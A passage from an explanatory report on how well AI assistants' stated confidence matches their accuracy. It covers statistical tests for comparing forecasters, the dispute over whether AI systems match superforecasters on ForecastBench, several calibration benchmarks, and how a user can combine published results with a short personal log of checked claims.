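The sample-size calculation from the earlier section also works for paired differences. With the same 80% power and 5% significance level, the number of questions needed is

n = (2.8 × s_d / difference)²

where 2.8 is the sum of the 1.96 and 0.84 used there. If s_d is 0.2, confirming the 0.014 difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 would take about 1,600 questions. Confirming the 0.002 difference between Claude and the volunteer would take about 78,000.

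*Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, from the forecasting platform Metaculus, tests such comparisons by simulation. In each of 1,000 contests, every event has a known probability, drawn uniformly between 0% and 100%. An ideal forecaster states that probability. Less skilled forecasters state it with random errors, which are smaller in percentage points when the probability is close to 0% or 100%. A paired test then compares the forecasters' log scores.

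With 100 questions, the test detected a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time. In contests of 50 questions, a forecaster whose probabilities were off by an average of 6.5 points beat the ideal forecaster about 24% of the time. A forecaster with twice as much noise won 8% of the time. These questions were independent, and real contests can be harder to judge because theirs may not be.

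A reader of the post suggested a simpler case, which shows why so many questions are necessary. Suppose every event has a 45% chance of happening. One forecaster always says 45% and the other always says 55%. When an event happens, the worse forecaster's Brier penalty is lower by 0.10, and when it doesn't, it is higher by 0.10. The better forecaster's average advantage is only

0.55 × 0.10 − 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.01

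while the standard deviation of the differences is almost 0.10. By the formula, detecting this advantage takes about 780 questions. The worse forecaster has a 24% chance of winning over 51 questions and an 8% chance over 201.

Another reader asked whether a difference matters if 100 questions can't reveal it. Metaculus replied that a consistent error of ten points does matter and could mislead a user who relies on stated confidence to decide which claims to check.

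These calculations compare overall scores. To compare calibration alone, a user can compare the two assistants' ECEs. An ECE isn't an average over questions, so the user can't calculate a difference for each question, but can instead draw many samples of the shared questions and calculate both ECEs on each sample.

Kong and colleagues did this with three small open models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. They compared each base model, which has learned only to continue text, with the version later trained to follow instructions. The base model had the lower ECE in all nine cases. They then looked for the smallest sample in which it would also come out ahead at least 97.5% of the time. Four of the nine results show how the number depends on the size of the difference:

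| Model and question set | Difference in ECE | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 25 points | 48 |
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU | 12 points | 110 |
| Qwen3 8B, CommonsenseQA | 7 points | 197 |
| Ministral 3 8B, CommonsenseQA | 3 points | 750 |

Eight of the nine cases took fewer than 200 answers, but most of those differences were large. The figure of 750 is also too low for someone collecting new answers. CommonsenseQA has only 1,221 questions in this test, so samples of 750 overlap heavily and vary less than samples of new questions would. Correcting for this raises the number to roughly 850 to 1,900 answers. On ConfidenceBench, the ECEs of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 differ by only 0.2 points, so comparing their calibration would take far more answers.

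### Picking the best of many

The more assistants a user compares, the better the luckiest one will look. If 15 equally good assistants each answered 200 different questions and their scores had a standard error of 0.014, the best would typically look about 0.025 better than the average. Fifteen assistants also form 105 pairs, and testing every pair at the 5% significance level would produce about five false differences.

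Splitting one assistant's record by topic has the same effect. Suppose a calibrated assistant makes 100 claims at 80% confidence, ten on each of ten topics. It has a 68% chance of getting all ten right on at least one topic, and a 72% chance of getting six or fewer right on at least one. A user could easily conclude that it is excellent on history and overconfident on law when it is equally good at both. Nel's KalshiBench results include topics with only one to four questions.

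The simplest remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of tests, as in the previous section's test of overlapping forecasts. With 105 pairs, each difference would need a p-value below 0.0005 to count as significant, so the test would miss many real differences.

A user can avoid such a severe correction by picking the best assistant on one set of questions and testing it on another. Metaculus does this in FutureEval, a series of contests between AI forecasting bots and human professionals chosen for their records. In spring 2026, it picked the ten best bots on questions that the professionals had not answered, then compared the two teams on 99 other questions, so the bots' luck in qualifying couldn't raise their scores in the final.

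Several small differences in the same direction can also be convincing together. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned. The version with more reasoning did better in all eight pairs, which would happen by chance once in 256 times if the pairs were independent. But the bots all answered the same questions, so the evidence is weaker than that.

### Have AI systems matched superforecasters?

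All these problems arise in a dispute over ForecastBench, a public ranking of forecasters. The ranking uses a version of the Brier score, so the dispute is about the overall quality of the forecasts, and calibration is only one part of that. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and the other half are generated from data series such as share prices.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reported that several AI systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. The best of them, from Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The one-sided p-values for a difference in overall accuracy were 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

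High p-values are weak evidence of equality. If a system were worse than the superforecasters by one standard error, such a test would fail to detect the difference about 74% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the confidence intervals overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead. It also notes that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

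Comparing the original superforecasters with the latest models requires the difficulty adjustment described in the earlier section on the Brier score, because the two groups share no questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains. For market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market price's Brier penalty from each forecaster's. This pairs each forecaster with the market, but it does not pair the AI systems with the humans.

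*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the public data, reports that the superforecasters beat the market price by 0.0173 on 57 questions and that Cassi's system beat it by 0.0220 on other questions. Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is therefore about 0.005, and the confidence intervals for the two results imply a margin of error of about 0.024 either way. The superforecasters could be well ahead of Cassi's system on market questions, or well behind it.

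Having many entries is another problem. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price, using a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. By this test, 442 were worse than the price and none was better.

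Without the correction, only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) beat the price. Dominus argues that these two don't need correcting because other people had already singled them out. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which drew attention because it ranked first, partly on the same outcomes the test then used.

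Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though they normally work in teams and revise often. It also argues that many market questions are easy to answer from databases, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, but these objections limit what the comparison can show about superforecasters at their best.

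Another of its objections is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent price for each market question, and one model's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with those prices. Dominus found that ForecastBench's own test models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, on a 100-point index where always saying 50% scores 50. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. But the superforecasters, who also saw the prices, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6, so copying the prices they were shown can't explain their results.

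Good Judgment also pointed to Metaculus, whose professionals had beaten the bots in every contest "by a large margin". The gap narrowed in later contests. FutureEval gives both teams the same questions and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Its score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave the actual outcome. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots were behind by 20 points, roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome 66% and 80%. In spring 2026, Metaculus found them behind by 1.25 points, or 79% against 80%, with a 95% interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead.

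In the next contest, the bots trailed by only 0.26 points, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Together, these figures imply a margin of error of about 6 points, so the summer result is less precise than the spring one even though it is closer to zero. Because the teams answered the same questions, these contests are better evidence than ForecastBench that AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters, but they don't show that the systems are ahead.

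On 19 November, the blogger Alexander (2026) still cited the July post in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* as evidence that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance". The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which could give both sides the same questions. Good Judgment expects the new round only to start the comparison over if it repeats the design of the last one. Its market questions may also take years to resolve, since only 57 of the 90 that the superforecasters answered in July 2024 had resolved by August 2026.

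## How well calibrated are AI assistants when tested?

In most tests, AI assistants are overconfident, but how much depends heavily on the difficulty of the questions, and on easy questions they are often underconfident. The broadest evidence comes from Michael and colleagues, who in May 2026 reported a test of eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. They preregistered the study, committing to a plan of analysis in advance. Five of the models are marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The researchers classed the other six as chat models: Claude Haiku 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

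On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The paper's separate results for each model and question set give lower averages, about 81% and 72% if every question counts equally, but the gap is nine points either way. Averaging the eleven models on five of the sets shows how much it varies:

| Question set | Task | Questions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
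| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 173 | 82% | 94% | −12 points |
| SciQ | Science trivia | 995 | 91% | 96% | −5 points |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 92% | 82% | 10 points |
| HaluEval | Judging supplied answers, about half of them false | 1,790 | 69% | 52% | 17 points |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles | 86 | 84% | 59% | 25 points |

If the test had used only the first two sets, AI assistants would have appeared underconfident. The nine-point gap therefore reflects this mix of questions as much as the models.

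The average for the logic puzzles combines two very different groups of models. DeepSeek-R1, o3 and the two Gemini models got 95% to 97% of the puzzles right and stated 94% confidence on average. The other seven models got 37% right and stated 78% confidence, so only the models that did poorly were badly overconfident. The researchers removed every puzzle that any model had failed to answer in a usable form, which left 86 of 230, so the results may not hold for the full set.

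### How noise produces the hard-easy effect

Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and had documented it in people by 1977. Even a perfectly calibrated assistant can show it if it can't tell exactly how hard each question is, so the pattern isn't necessarily a sign of bias.

Suppose an assistant answers 100 easy questions, of which it gets 90% right, and 100 hard ones, of which it gets 50% right. It judges the difficulty correctly three times out of four. The questions that seem easy to it are then 75 easy ones and 25 hard ones, and it gets 75 × 0.9 + 25 × 0.5 = 80 of them right. By the same calculation, it gets 60 of the 100 that seem hard right. If it states 80% for the questions that seem easy and 60% for those that seem hard, it is calibrated at both levels. But someone who sorts the questions by their real difficulty will see this:

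| | Stated at 80% | Stated at 60% | Mean confidence | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy questions | 75 | 25 | 75% | 90% |
| 100 hard questions | 25 | 75 | 65% | 50% |

The assistant seems underconfident by 15 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 15 on the hard ones. Sorting by real difficulty uses information the assistant didn't have, so Dawid's rule for fair tests excludes it.

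In this example the two errors cancel, and the mean confidence and hit rate over all 200 questions are both 70%. They would not cancel if the test had more hard questions than the assistant usually gets. With 150 hard questions and 50 easy ones, its mean confidence would be 67.5% and its hit rate 60%, a gap of 7.5 points. Michael and colleagues accept that hard questions explain part of the overconfidence they found, but suggest that another part comes from gaps in knowledge that a model does not detect.

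Luck can add to the effect when the same outcomes determine both a topic's difficulty and the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, because a few unlucky errors make a topic look both harder and more overconfident. A cleaner test would measure difficulty without using those outcomes.

### LifeEval: a test that needs no outcomes

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, the sixth question set, to provide such a measure. Each question asks for a guess at a person's age at death and the probability that the guess is within a given number of years, called the radius, of the actual age. The researchers compare that probability with US life tables. The 808 questions vary the person's sex, current age and the radius, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

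The tables list the chance that a person who reaches a given age will die before the next birthday. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this chance is 15% at age 90, 17% at 91 and 19% at 92. A model guesses that a man of 90 will die at 91, with a radius of one year. The guess is right if he dies at 90, at 91 or at 92, and to die at 92 he must first survive the two earlier years:

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.17 + 0.85 × 0.83 × 0.19 = 0.43

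If the model states 60%, it is overconfident by 17 points on this question. The researchers can calculate that without observing a single death.

LifeEval removes the noise from sampling outcomes, so the reasoning models' average ECE of 0.037 reflects small but real errors. On an ordinary test of the same length, that score would be indistinguishable from perfect calibration. By the formula for chance-level ECE, a perfectly calibrated assistant would score about 0.036 on 808 ordinary questions with ten bins.

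| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Mean true probability of the guesses | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between stated and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Confidences that are multiples of 5% | 61% | 91% |

The best possible guesses would have had a mean probability of 56.8%, so the reasoning models and chat models guessed almost equally well. They differed in how closely their stated confidence matched the chance of being right. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.063 for Claude Sonnet 4 among the reasoning models, and from 0.085 for GPT-4o to 0.267 for Claude Haiku 3 among the chat models.

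The hard-easy effect was strong, with the models overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. With a radius of one year, the eleven models' stated confidence averaged 34%, but their guesses had about a 10% chance of being right. With a radius of 20 years, their stated confidence averaged 80.5%, and their guesses had a 92% chance of being right. Not knowing the difficulty doesn't explain this well, because the question states the radius. Claude Haiku 3's stated confidence must have stayed roughly the same regardless of difficulty, because its overconfidence rose by ten points for every ten-point fall in the best achievable probability.

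Comparing the two groups doesn't prove that reasoning improves calibration, since the models also differ in size, age and maker. The "reasoning" and "chat" labels also may not show which models reasoned at length during the test. The two Claude models in the reasoning group got less than half of the logic puzzles right, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the chat group, got 97%.

Memorisation is another possible explanation, because the life tables are public. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 check answers for signs that a model was using specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence of this in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3, the three models with the lowest ECEs. But Claude Sonnet 3.7's ECE was still only 0.037 on the 692 of its answers with no such evidence. The hard-easy effect also remained when the researchers kept only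 answers without signs of memorised values.

The "true" probabilities come from tables that apply the death rates of a single year, 2022, to a person's whole remaining life. A model that reasonably predicts that death rates will change over the next 50 years would therefore lose marks.

Good calibration on LifeEval often didn't carry over to other kinds of questions in the same study. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on LifeEval, stated 99% confidence on the true-or-false trivia but was right 85% of the time. On the reading questions, o3 stated 76% confidence and was right 98% of the time. LifeEval asks about variation among people, for which good statistics exist. When a user asks for the date of a treaty, the uncertainty is about whether the model remembers it correctly.

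### Does confidence show which answers are right?

An October 2026 study found almost no useful signal in the confidence of several newer models. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?", written by a male aged 17, a female aged 28 and a male aged 45. The models had to match each answer to its writer and state their confidence in each match from 0 to 100. In July 2026, Lee ran 1,081 sessions and kept 3,225 scored responses, all about the same three texts.

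The table shows confidence and accuracy when the models were given the texts without background. The correlation between confidence and being right also includes results from three versions of the task with added context or instructions.

| Model | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Correlation | Responses in the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 94% | 0.12 | 324 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 76% | −0.14 | 201 |
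| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 63% | −0.02 | 309 |
| Grok 4.5 | 73% | 35% | −0.21 | 393 |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 25% | −0.27 | 396 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88% | 23% | 0.02 | 396 |

Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and only slightly. GPT-5.6 Sol's mean confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly, but its confidence didn't indicate which matches were right. DeepSeek V4 nearly always stated a confidence close to 88%, which left little variation to help distinguish right matches from wrong ones.

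These correlations are less certain than their p-values suggest. Each session produced three matches, and getting one wrong guarantees that at least one other is wrong too. Because the matches are related, a cautious analysis counts sessions instead, which divides the sample sizes by three. Claude Fable 5's p-value then rises from 0.032 to about 0.22, and Gemini's negative correlation is no longer significant either. The correlations for Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o remain significant.

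The choice of texts matters more. Lee used this set because it contradicts stereotypes. The 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer, and the 45-year-old wrote about hockey tickets. A model that relies on the usual cues will be most confident where those cues are strongest, and here they point to the wrong person. The same model's confidence could be informative on ordinary texts, where formal writing more often comes from adults. Lee presents the work as a case study and warns against treating its accuracy figures as general rates.

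Tests with more varied questions do find that confidence carries information about accuracy. Michael and colleagues report a strong positive relationship between the two across their question sets, and most models on ConfidenceBench scored better than they would have by always stating their overall accuracy. LifeEval's correlations of 0.94 and 0.48 are far higher than any in the table above, but they compare confidence with a true probability instead of a single right or wrong answer. Even very informative confidence correlates only modestly with single outcomes. The correlation is 0.44 for Split, the calibrated assistant from the first section that says 90% or 50%.

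The confidence signal can also vary between tasks for closely related models. GPT-5.6 Sol's mean confidence was right here but its confidence ranking was useless, which is nearly the opposite of what Khaitan and colleagues found for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on geometry problems.

### More confident in its own answers

A model's confidence in an answer can depend on who seems to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (June 2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this on six open models: two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU and presented each of the four options in turn as the answer, once as the model's own earlier reply and once in the user's message. The model then stated its confidence that the answer was correct.

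Stated percentages were 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared to be the model's own. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for the larger Llama to 35 points for the larger Qwen. When the models instead chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to a number, the average difference was 27 points. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 11 points for percentages and 22 for phrases.

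Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had reason to give. The wording may also have contributed, since the percentage prompt used "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. Xia and colleagues found that small changes of wording can move stated confidence by several points.

The researchers propose presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it, then asking the model how confident it is in that answer. In their main test, this lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of the stated percentages by an average of 0.18 for the open models and by 0.09 for GPT-5.2. That test probably exaggerates the benefit, because three-quarters of the answers shown were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved the score. In ordinary use, a model might be right about 80% of its own answers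 and state 90% confidence. Lowering its stated confidence by 18 points, to 72%, would change it from 10 points overconfident to 8 points underconfident.

Further tests on the open models give the proposal some support. On school mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU questions without listed options, the ECE of stated percentages was still lower when the answer seemed to come from the user, by 0.06 to 0.15 on average. But even then the models weren't consistent. In the multiple-choice test, their confidences in the four options should have added up to 100%, but the totals were between 198% and 315% for answers in the model's own turn and between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's, depending on how the researchers asked.

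The same effect may have influenced the HaluEval result. Michael and colleagues told each model that it had written the supplied answers, though about half were deliberately false. Claude Sonnet 4 stated 96% confidence on average, while o3 stated 54%, close to the 52% of answers that were true. The study had no version that attributed the answers to someone else, so it's unclear how much of Claude's overconfidence came from that framing.

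### Forecasts of real events

KalshiBench tested forecasts of real events, but confusion over what the stated numbers meant makes its results hard to interpret. Prophet Arena, a larger benchmark, asks for the probability of each outcome directly. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, used it to test 23 models on 1,367 events that had resolved before 11 October 2025. They report these results for five of the models and for Kalshi's market prices:

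| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 ± 0.006 | 0.042 |
| Market price | 0.187 ± 0.006 | 0.069 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 ± 0.005 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 ± 0.006 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 ± 0.007 | 0.067 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 ± 0.008 | 0.060 |

An ECE of about 0.04 is low, but the models had a lot of help. Each received the same recent news and the current market prices, so it could start from the price and adjust it. Sports made up 76% of the events, but the researchers report similar results when they weighted the categories more equally.

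Chance accounts for more of an ECE of 0.04 when the record contains fewer independent outcomes. The 1,367 events included 72,136 yes-or-no markets, an average of 53 per event. If all the markets were independent, the chance-level ECE with ten bins would be about 0.004. But many are closely related; for example, only one team can win a championship. With one independent outcome per event, the chance level would be about 0.027, more than half the scores of the best models. In either case, the differences between 0.041, 0.042 and 0.043 are too small to be meaningful.

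ECE also counts every market equally, so events with long lists of candidates have the most influence. Most candidates on such a list lose, and a forecaster can be nearly calibrated on them by giving each a few percent chance of winning. The Brier score avoids this weighting by averaging within each event first, and on that measure GPT-5 and the market price scored too close to tell apart.

Good calibration didn't make the models profitable. Yang and colleagues simulated a $1 bet on each market, using each model's probabilities to choose a side. GPT-5 had the best return of the five, getting back 94 cents for every dollar bet.

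The September 2026 study *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* gave models much less help. It used 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket and showed the models only the question, without news or prices. About half of the questions had resolved on or after 30 June 2025, and the main results cover these:

| Model | Brier score | Brier score of the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.216 |
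| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.217 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.216 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.216 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.216 |

All four Claude models beat a constant forecast of the base rate by a small but statistically significant margin. The larger Qwen model did not clearly beat it, and the smaller one did worse. Newer Claude models were no better than older ones.

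Forecasts by Claude Opus (version not specified in the study) had a Brier score of 0.193, which is the sum of reliability (0.012) and uncertainty (0.215) minus resolution (0.034). The square root of 0.012 is 0.11, so the stated probabilities were typically about 11 points from the observed frequencies. With about 1,500 questions, luck explains only a small part of that gap. Perfect calibration would have lowered the score to 0.181. The remaining error came from a lack of information about which events would happen, which is unsurprising because the model was given no news.

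The study lists January 2026 as the training cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and about 480 of that model's 1,152 questions had resolved before then. This contradicts the study's description of the questions as later than the training of all four Claude models. Sonnet 4.6's training data may have included some of the answers, but the model scored no better than Sonnet 4.5.

An agent that can do its own research may instead be underconfident. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes forecasts on questions from October 2025 in which a Claude Opus 4.6 agent seemed to give its own analysis too little weight. One question was whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's mayoral election. The agent multiplied the 1.1 million votes in the primary by 1.22, the historical ratio of general-election votes to primary votes, and got 1.34 million. It then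 called the ratio unstable and gave a probability of 25%. More than 2 million people voted. In another case, the agent identified a way the UN Security Council could come to adopt a ceasefire resolution and gave it an 8% chance. The Council then adopted one in that way.

These examples come from an audit of 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, so they can't show how common the problem is. A perfectly calibrated agent that gave an 8% chance to each of 100 events would see about eight of them happen, and an audit of its worst forecasts would find those eight. The audit also included an 85% forecast that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% of its value by the end of the year, but it lost only about 5%.

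"Underconfident" is also ambiguous in such cases. A probability of 8% for "yes" is a confidence of 92% in "no", so the Security Council forecast would count as a very confident mistake in a track record. FutureSearch uses the word to mean that the agent had too little confidence in the conclusion its reasoning supported. A user can notice this only by reading the reasoning, because the number alone looks like overconfidence in the opposite answer.

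### What the newest models' makers report

AI labs publish system cards, long documents of test results, when they release new models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (9 June 2026) describes tests of factual errors and of "overconfidence", but neither test compares stated probabilities with how often the model was right.

The tests of factual errors used four sets of questions that the model had to answer from memory. Anthropic marked each reply as correct, incorrect or an abstention and subtracted the number of incorrect answers from the number of correct ones. Under this rule, a model with probability p of being right gains p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average by answering and nothing by abstaining, so it should answer whenever p is above 50%. The score therefore depends partly on whether the model can tell when it is more likely to be right than wrong.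 It doesn't distinguish 60% confidence from 99%, since the model should answer in both cases. The score also depends on how much the model knows, and it doesn't separate the two abilities. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong has the same net score, 20, as one that gets 20 right and abstains on the rest.

Mythos 5 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on all four sets because it answered more questions correctly. Opus 4.8 gave the fewest wrong answers on three of the four, and its improvement over earlier models came mostly from abstaining when uncertain.

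Anthropic tested overconfidence by asking for the exact command to run a software tool that was not in the model's training data. When Mythos 5 had no way to find out the command, it always said it didn't know. When a user supplied a subtly wrong example and the model could check it, Mythos 5 was more likely than Opus 4.8 to run the command first and correct itself afterwards. This is useful evidence about caution, but it doesn't measure how often answers given with, say, 80% confidence are correct.

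Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, came out on 1 September. On factual questions, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, so its net score was about the same. The card lists no test of stated confidence.

The direct evidence on models from mid-2026 comes from two narrow independent tests, Lee's three handwritten answers and the 87 geometry problems that Khaitan and colleagues gave to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. The broader studies, with hundreds or thousands of varied questions, all tested older models.

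## What can a user infer from "80% confident"?

An assistant's "80%" is best read as a label for a group of claims. To interpret it, the user needs a record of how often claims with that label turn out true. Most users will have at most ten or twenty outcomes of their own. Published tests have thousands, but they come from other people's questions and often from older models. The user can combine the two sources with a simple calculation.

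### Adding a short log to published results

Suppose published tests suggest that claims made with 80% confidence are right 70% of the time on similar questions. A user decides to count this result as 20 earlier claims, 14 of them true. The user then checks ten of the assistant's 80% claims and finds nine true, which brings the total to 23 out of 30, or 77%. If only five of the ten had been true, the total would have been 19 out of 30, or 63%.

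In general, if the published hit rate is r, its weight is m, and k of the user's own n claims are true,

estimate = (m × r + k) / (m + n)

Statisticians call this the beta-binomial update. It is the same Bayesian calculation as in the section on sample sizes, except that the prior is a beta distribution with parameters 14 and 6 instead of one that treats every hit rate as equally plausible. Each true claim adds 1 to the first parameter and each false claim adds 1 to the second, so the user only has to count them. The estimate is the probability that the assistant's next 80% claim is true.

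A single false claim lowers the estimate only from 70% to 67%, which is appropriate because one miss is weak evidence. Ten outcomes also leave the true hit rate uncertain. After nine hits in ten, its 95% interval still runs from 60% to 90%.

The result depends heavily on the weight:

| Weight of the published 70% | Estimate after 9 of 10 | Estimate after 5 of 10 | Spread the weight implies |
|---|---|---|---|
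| 5 | 83% | 57% | 19 points |
| 20 | 77% | 63% | 10 points |
| 100 | 72% | 68% | 5 points |

The last column can help the user choose a weight. *Bayesian Power‐Based Sample Size Determination for Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives the variance of a beta distribution with mean p and weight m as p(1 − p)/(m + 1). For a mean of 70% and a weight of 20, the standard deviation is √(0.21/21), or 10 percentage points. A weight of 20 therefore suits someone who thinks the hit rate on their own questions is probably within 10 points of the published figure and almost certainly within about 20.

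Medical researchers use the same method to bring earlier evidence into a trial. *A Bayesian Treatment Selection Design for Phase II Randomised Cancer Clinical Trials* describes such a prior as a number of "pseudo observations" and compares results with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per group of patients. A user can likewise try several weights, and if the conclusion is the same with 5 and with 100, the choice doesn't matter.

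### When published results deserve little weight

A test with 1,000 questions should get a weight below 1,000. Its size determines how accurately it measures the hit rate on its own questions, but the user's questions may have a different hit rate. The usual remedy, as in *From priors to performance* (2026), is to multiply the earlier study's size by a discount factor between 0 and 1. A factor of 0.02 gives 1,000 outcomes a weight of 20.

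Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived a formula for the best factor. For claims that are true or false, it gives the best weight as

1/weight = 1/N + 2D

where N is the number of published outcomes and D measures how far the published hit rate is from the user's own. (D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average difference in log score between the two rates.) If the published rate is 70% and the user's true rate is 60%,

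D = 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4) = 0.0216

The study's weight should then never exceed 1/(2D), or about 23 outcomes, however large the study is. The limit falls to 6 if the user's true rate is 50% and rises to 89 if it is 65%.

A simpler calculation gives nearly the same limits. Suppose the user's true hit rate is q and the published figure is off by d. The average squared error of the combined estimate is

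(m² × d² + n × q(1 − q)) / (m + n)²

This is smallest when m = q(1 − q)/d², whatever the length of the log. For true rates of 60% and 50%, the best weights are 24 and 6.

The user doesn't know d, but a rough guess is good enough. Reznik shows that using twice the best weight adds only about 0.15 to the total log score over all later predictions. Ignoring the mismatch is much worse. Suppose a study of 1,000 claims found a hit rate of 70%, and 10 of the user's own 20 claims are true. The estimate stays at 70% if the study gets full weight, but falls to 55% if the study counts as only 6 claims.

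Real differences between kinds of questions are large. In the tests by Michael and colleagues, the overconfidence gap ranged from −12 to 25 points across five question sets, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. A user who doesn't know which set resembles their own questions should use a weight of only about 8. Nine hits in ten would then give an estimate of 81%, and five in ten 59%.

The weight should be even lower if the test used an older model, used different tools or asked for confidence in different words. If it is unclear what the published numbers referred to, as with most models on KalshiBench, the best weight may be close to zero.

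The user's own outcomes can mislead too, and no prior will correct a log of selectively checked or closely related claims.

### When 60% and 90% mean the same thing

Suppose a user checks 200 of an assistant's claims about one subject and finds that 71 of the 100 made at 60% confidence were true, as were 74 of the 100 made at 90%. The assistant's confidence has almost no resolution, so the user should ignore it and give every claim of this kind the base rate of about 72%. A user who relied on the stated confidence would trust the 90% claims too much and waste checks on the 60% ones.

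A short log can't show this reliably. Suppose it has 20 claims at each level, with 14 true at one and 15 at the other. The hit rates differ by 5 points, but the standard error of the difference is 14 points, so a true difference of 30 points, which calibrated confidences would produce, is still just possible. With 100 claims at each level and the same hit rates, the standard error is 6 points, which rules out a 30-point difference.

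Until the log is long enough, the user can start every confidence level at the base rate for that kind of question and adjust each level's estimate with the beta-binomial update. For example, with a base rate of 72% and a prior weight of 20 claims, if an assistant got 19 of 20 claims right at 90% confidence, the estimate for that level would be about 84%. If accuracy doesn't differ between levels, the estimates rightly stay close to the base rate.

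Low resolution is common. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, four models answered two sets of multiple-choice questions without extended reasoning. The area under the ROC curve for their numerical confidence was between 0.51 and 0.68, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On one set, Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 more than 98% of the time.

After answering, each model had to choose between showing its answer to a fictitious user and replying "I don't know". The models' stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The difference in ROC area averaged 0.16 over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format, including some with reasoning models. If this holds in ordinary use, asking an assistant whether it stands by a confident answer adds little, because the reply mostly repeats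 the stated confidence. It may add something, though, since the models withheld wrong answers somewhat more often than right ones.

Comparing confidences between assistants is riskier still. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems. On some questions, a team answered first and then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one system answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%.

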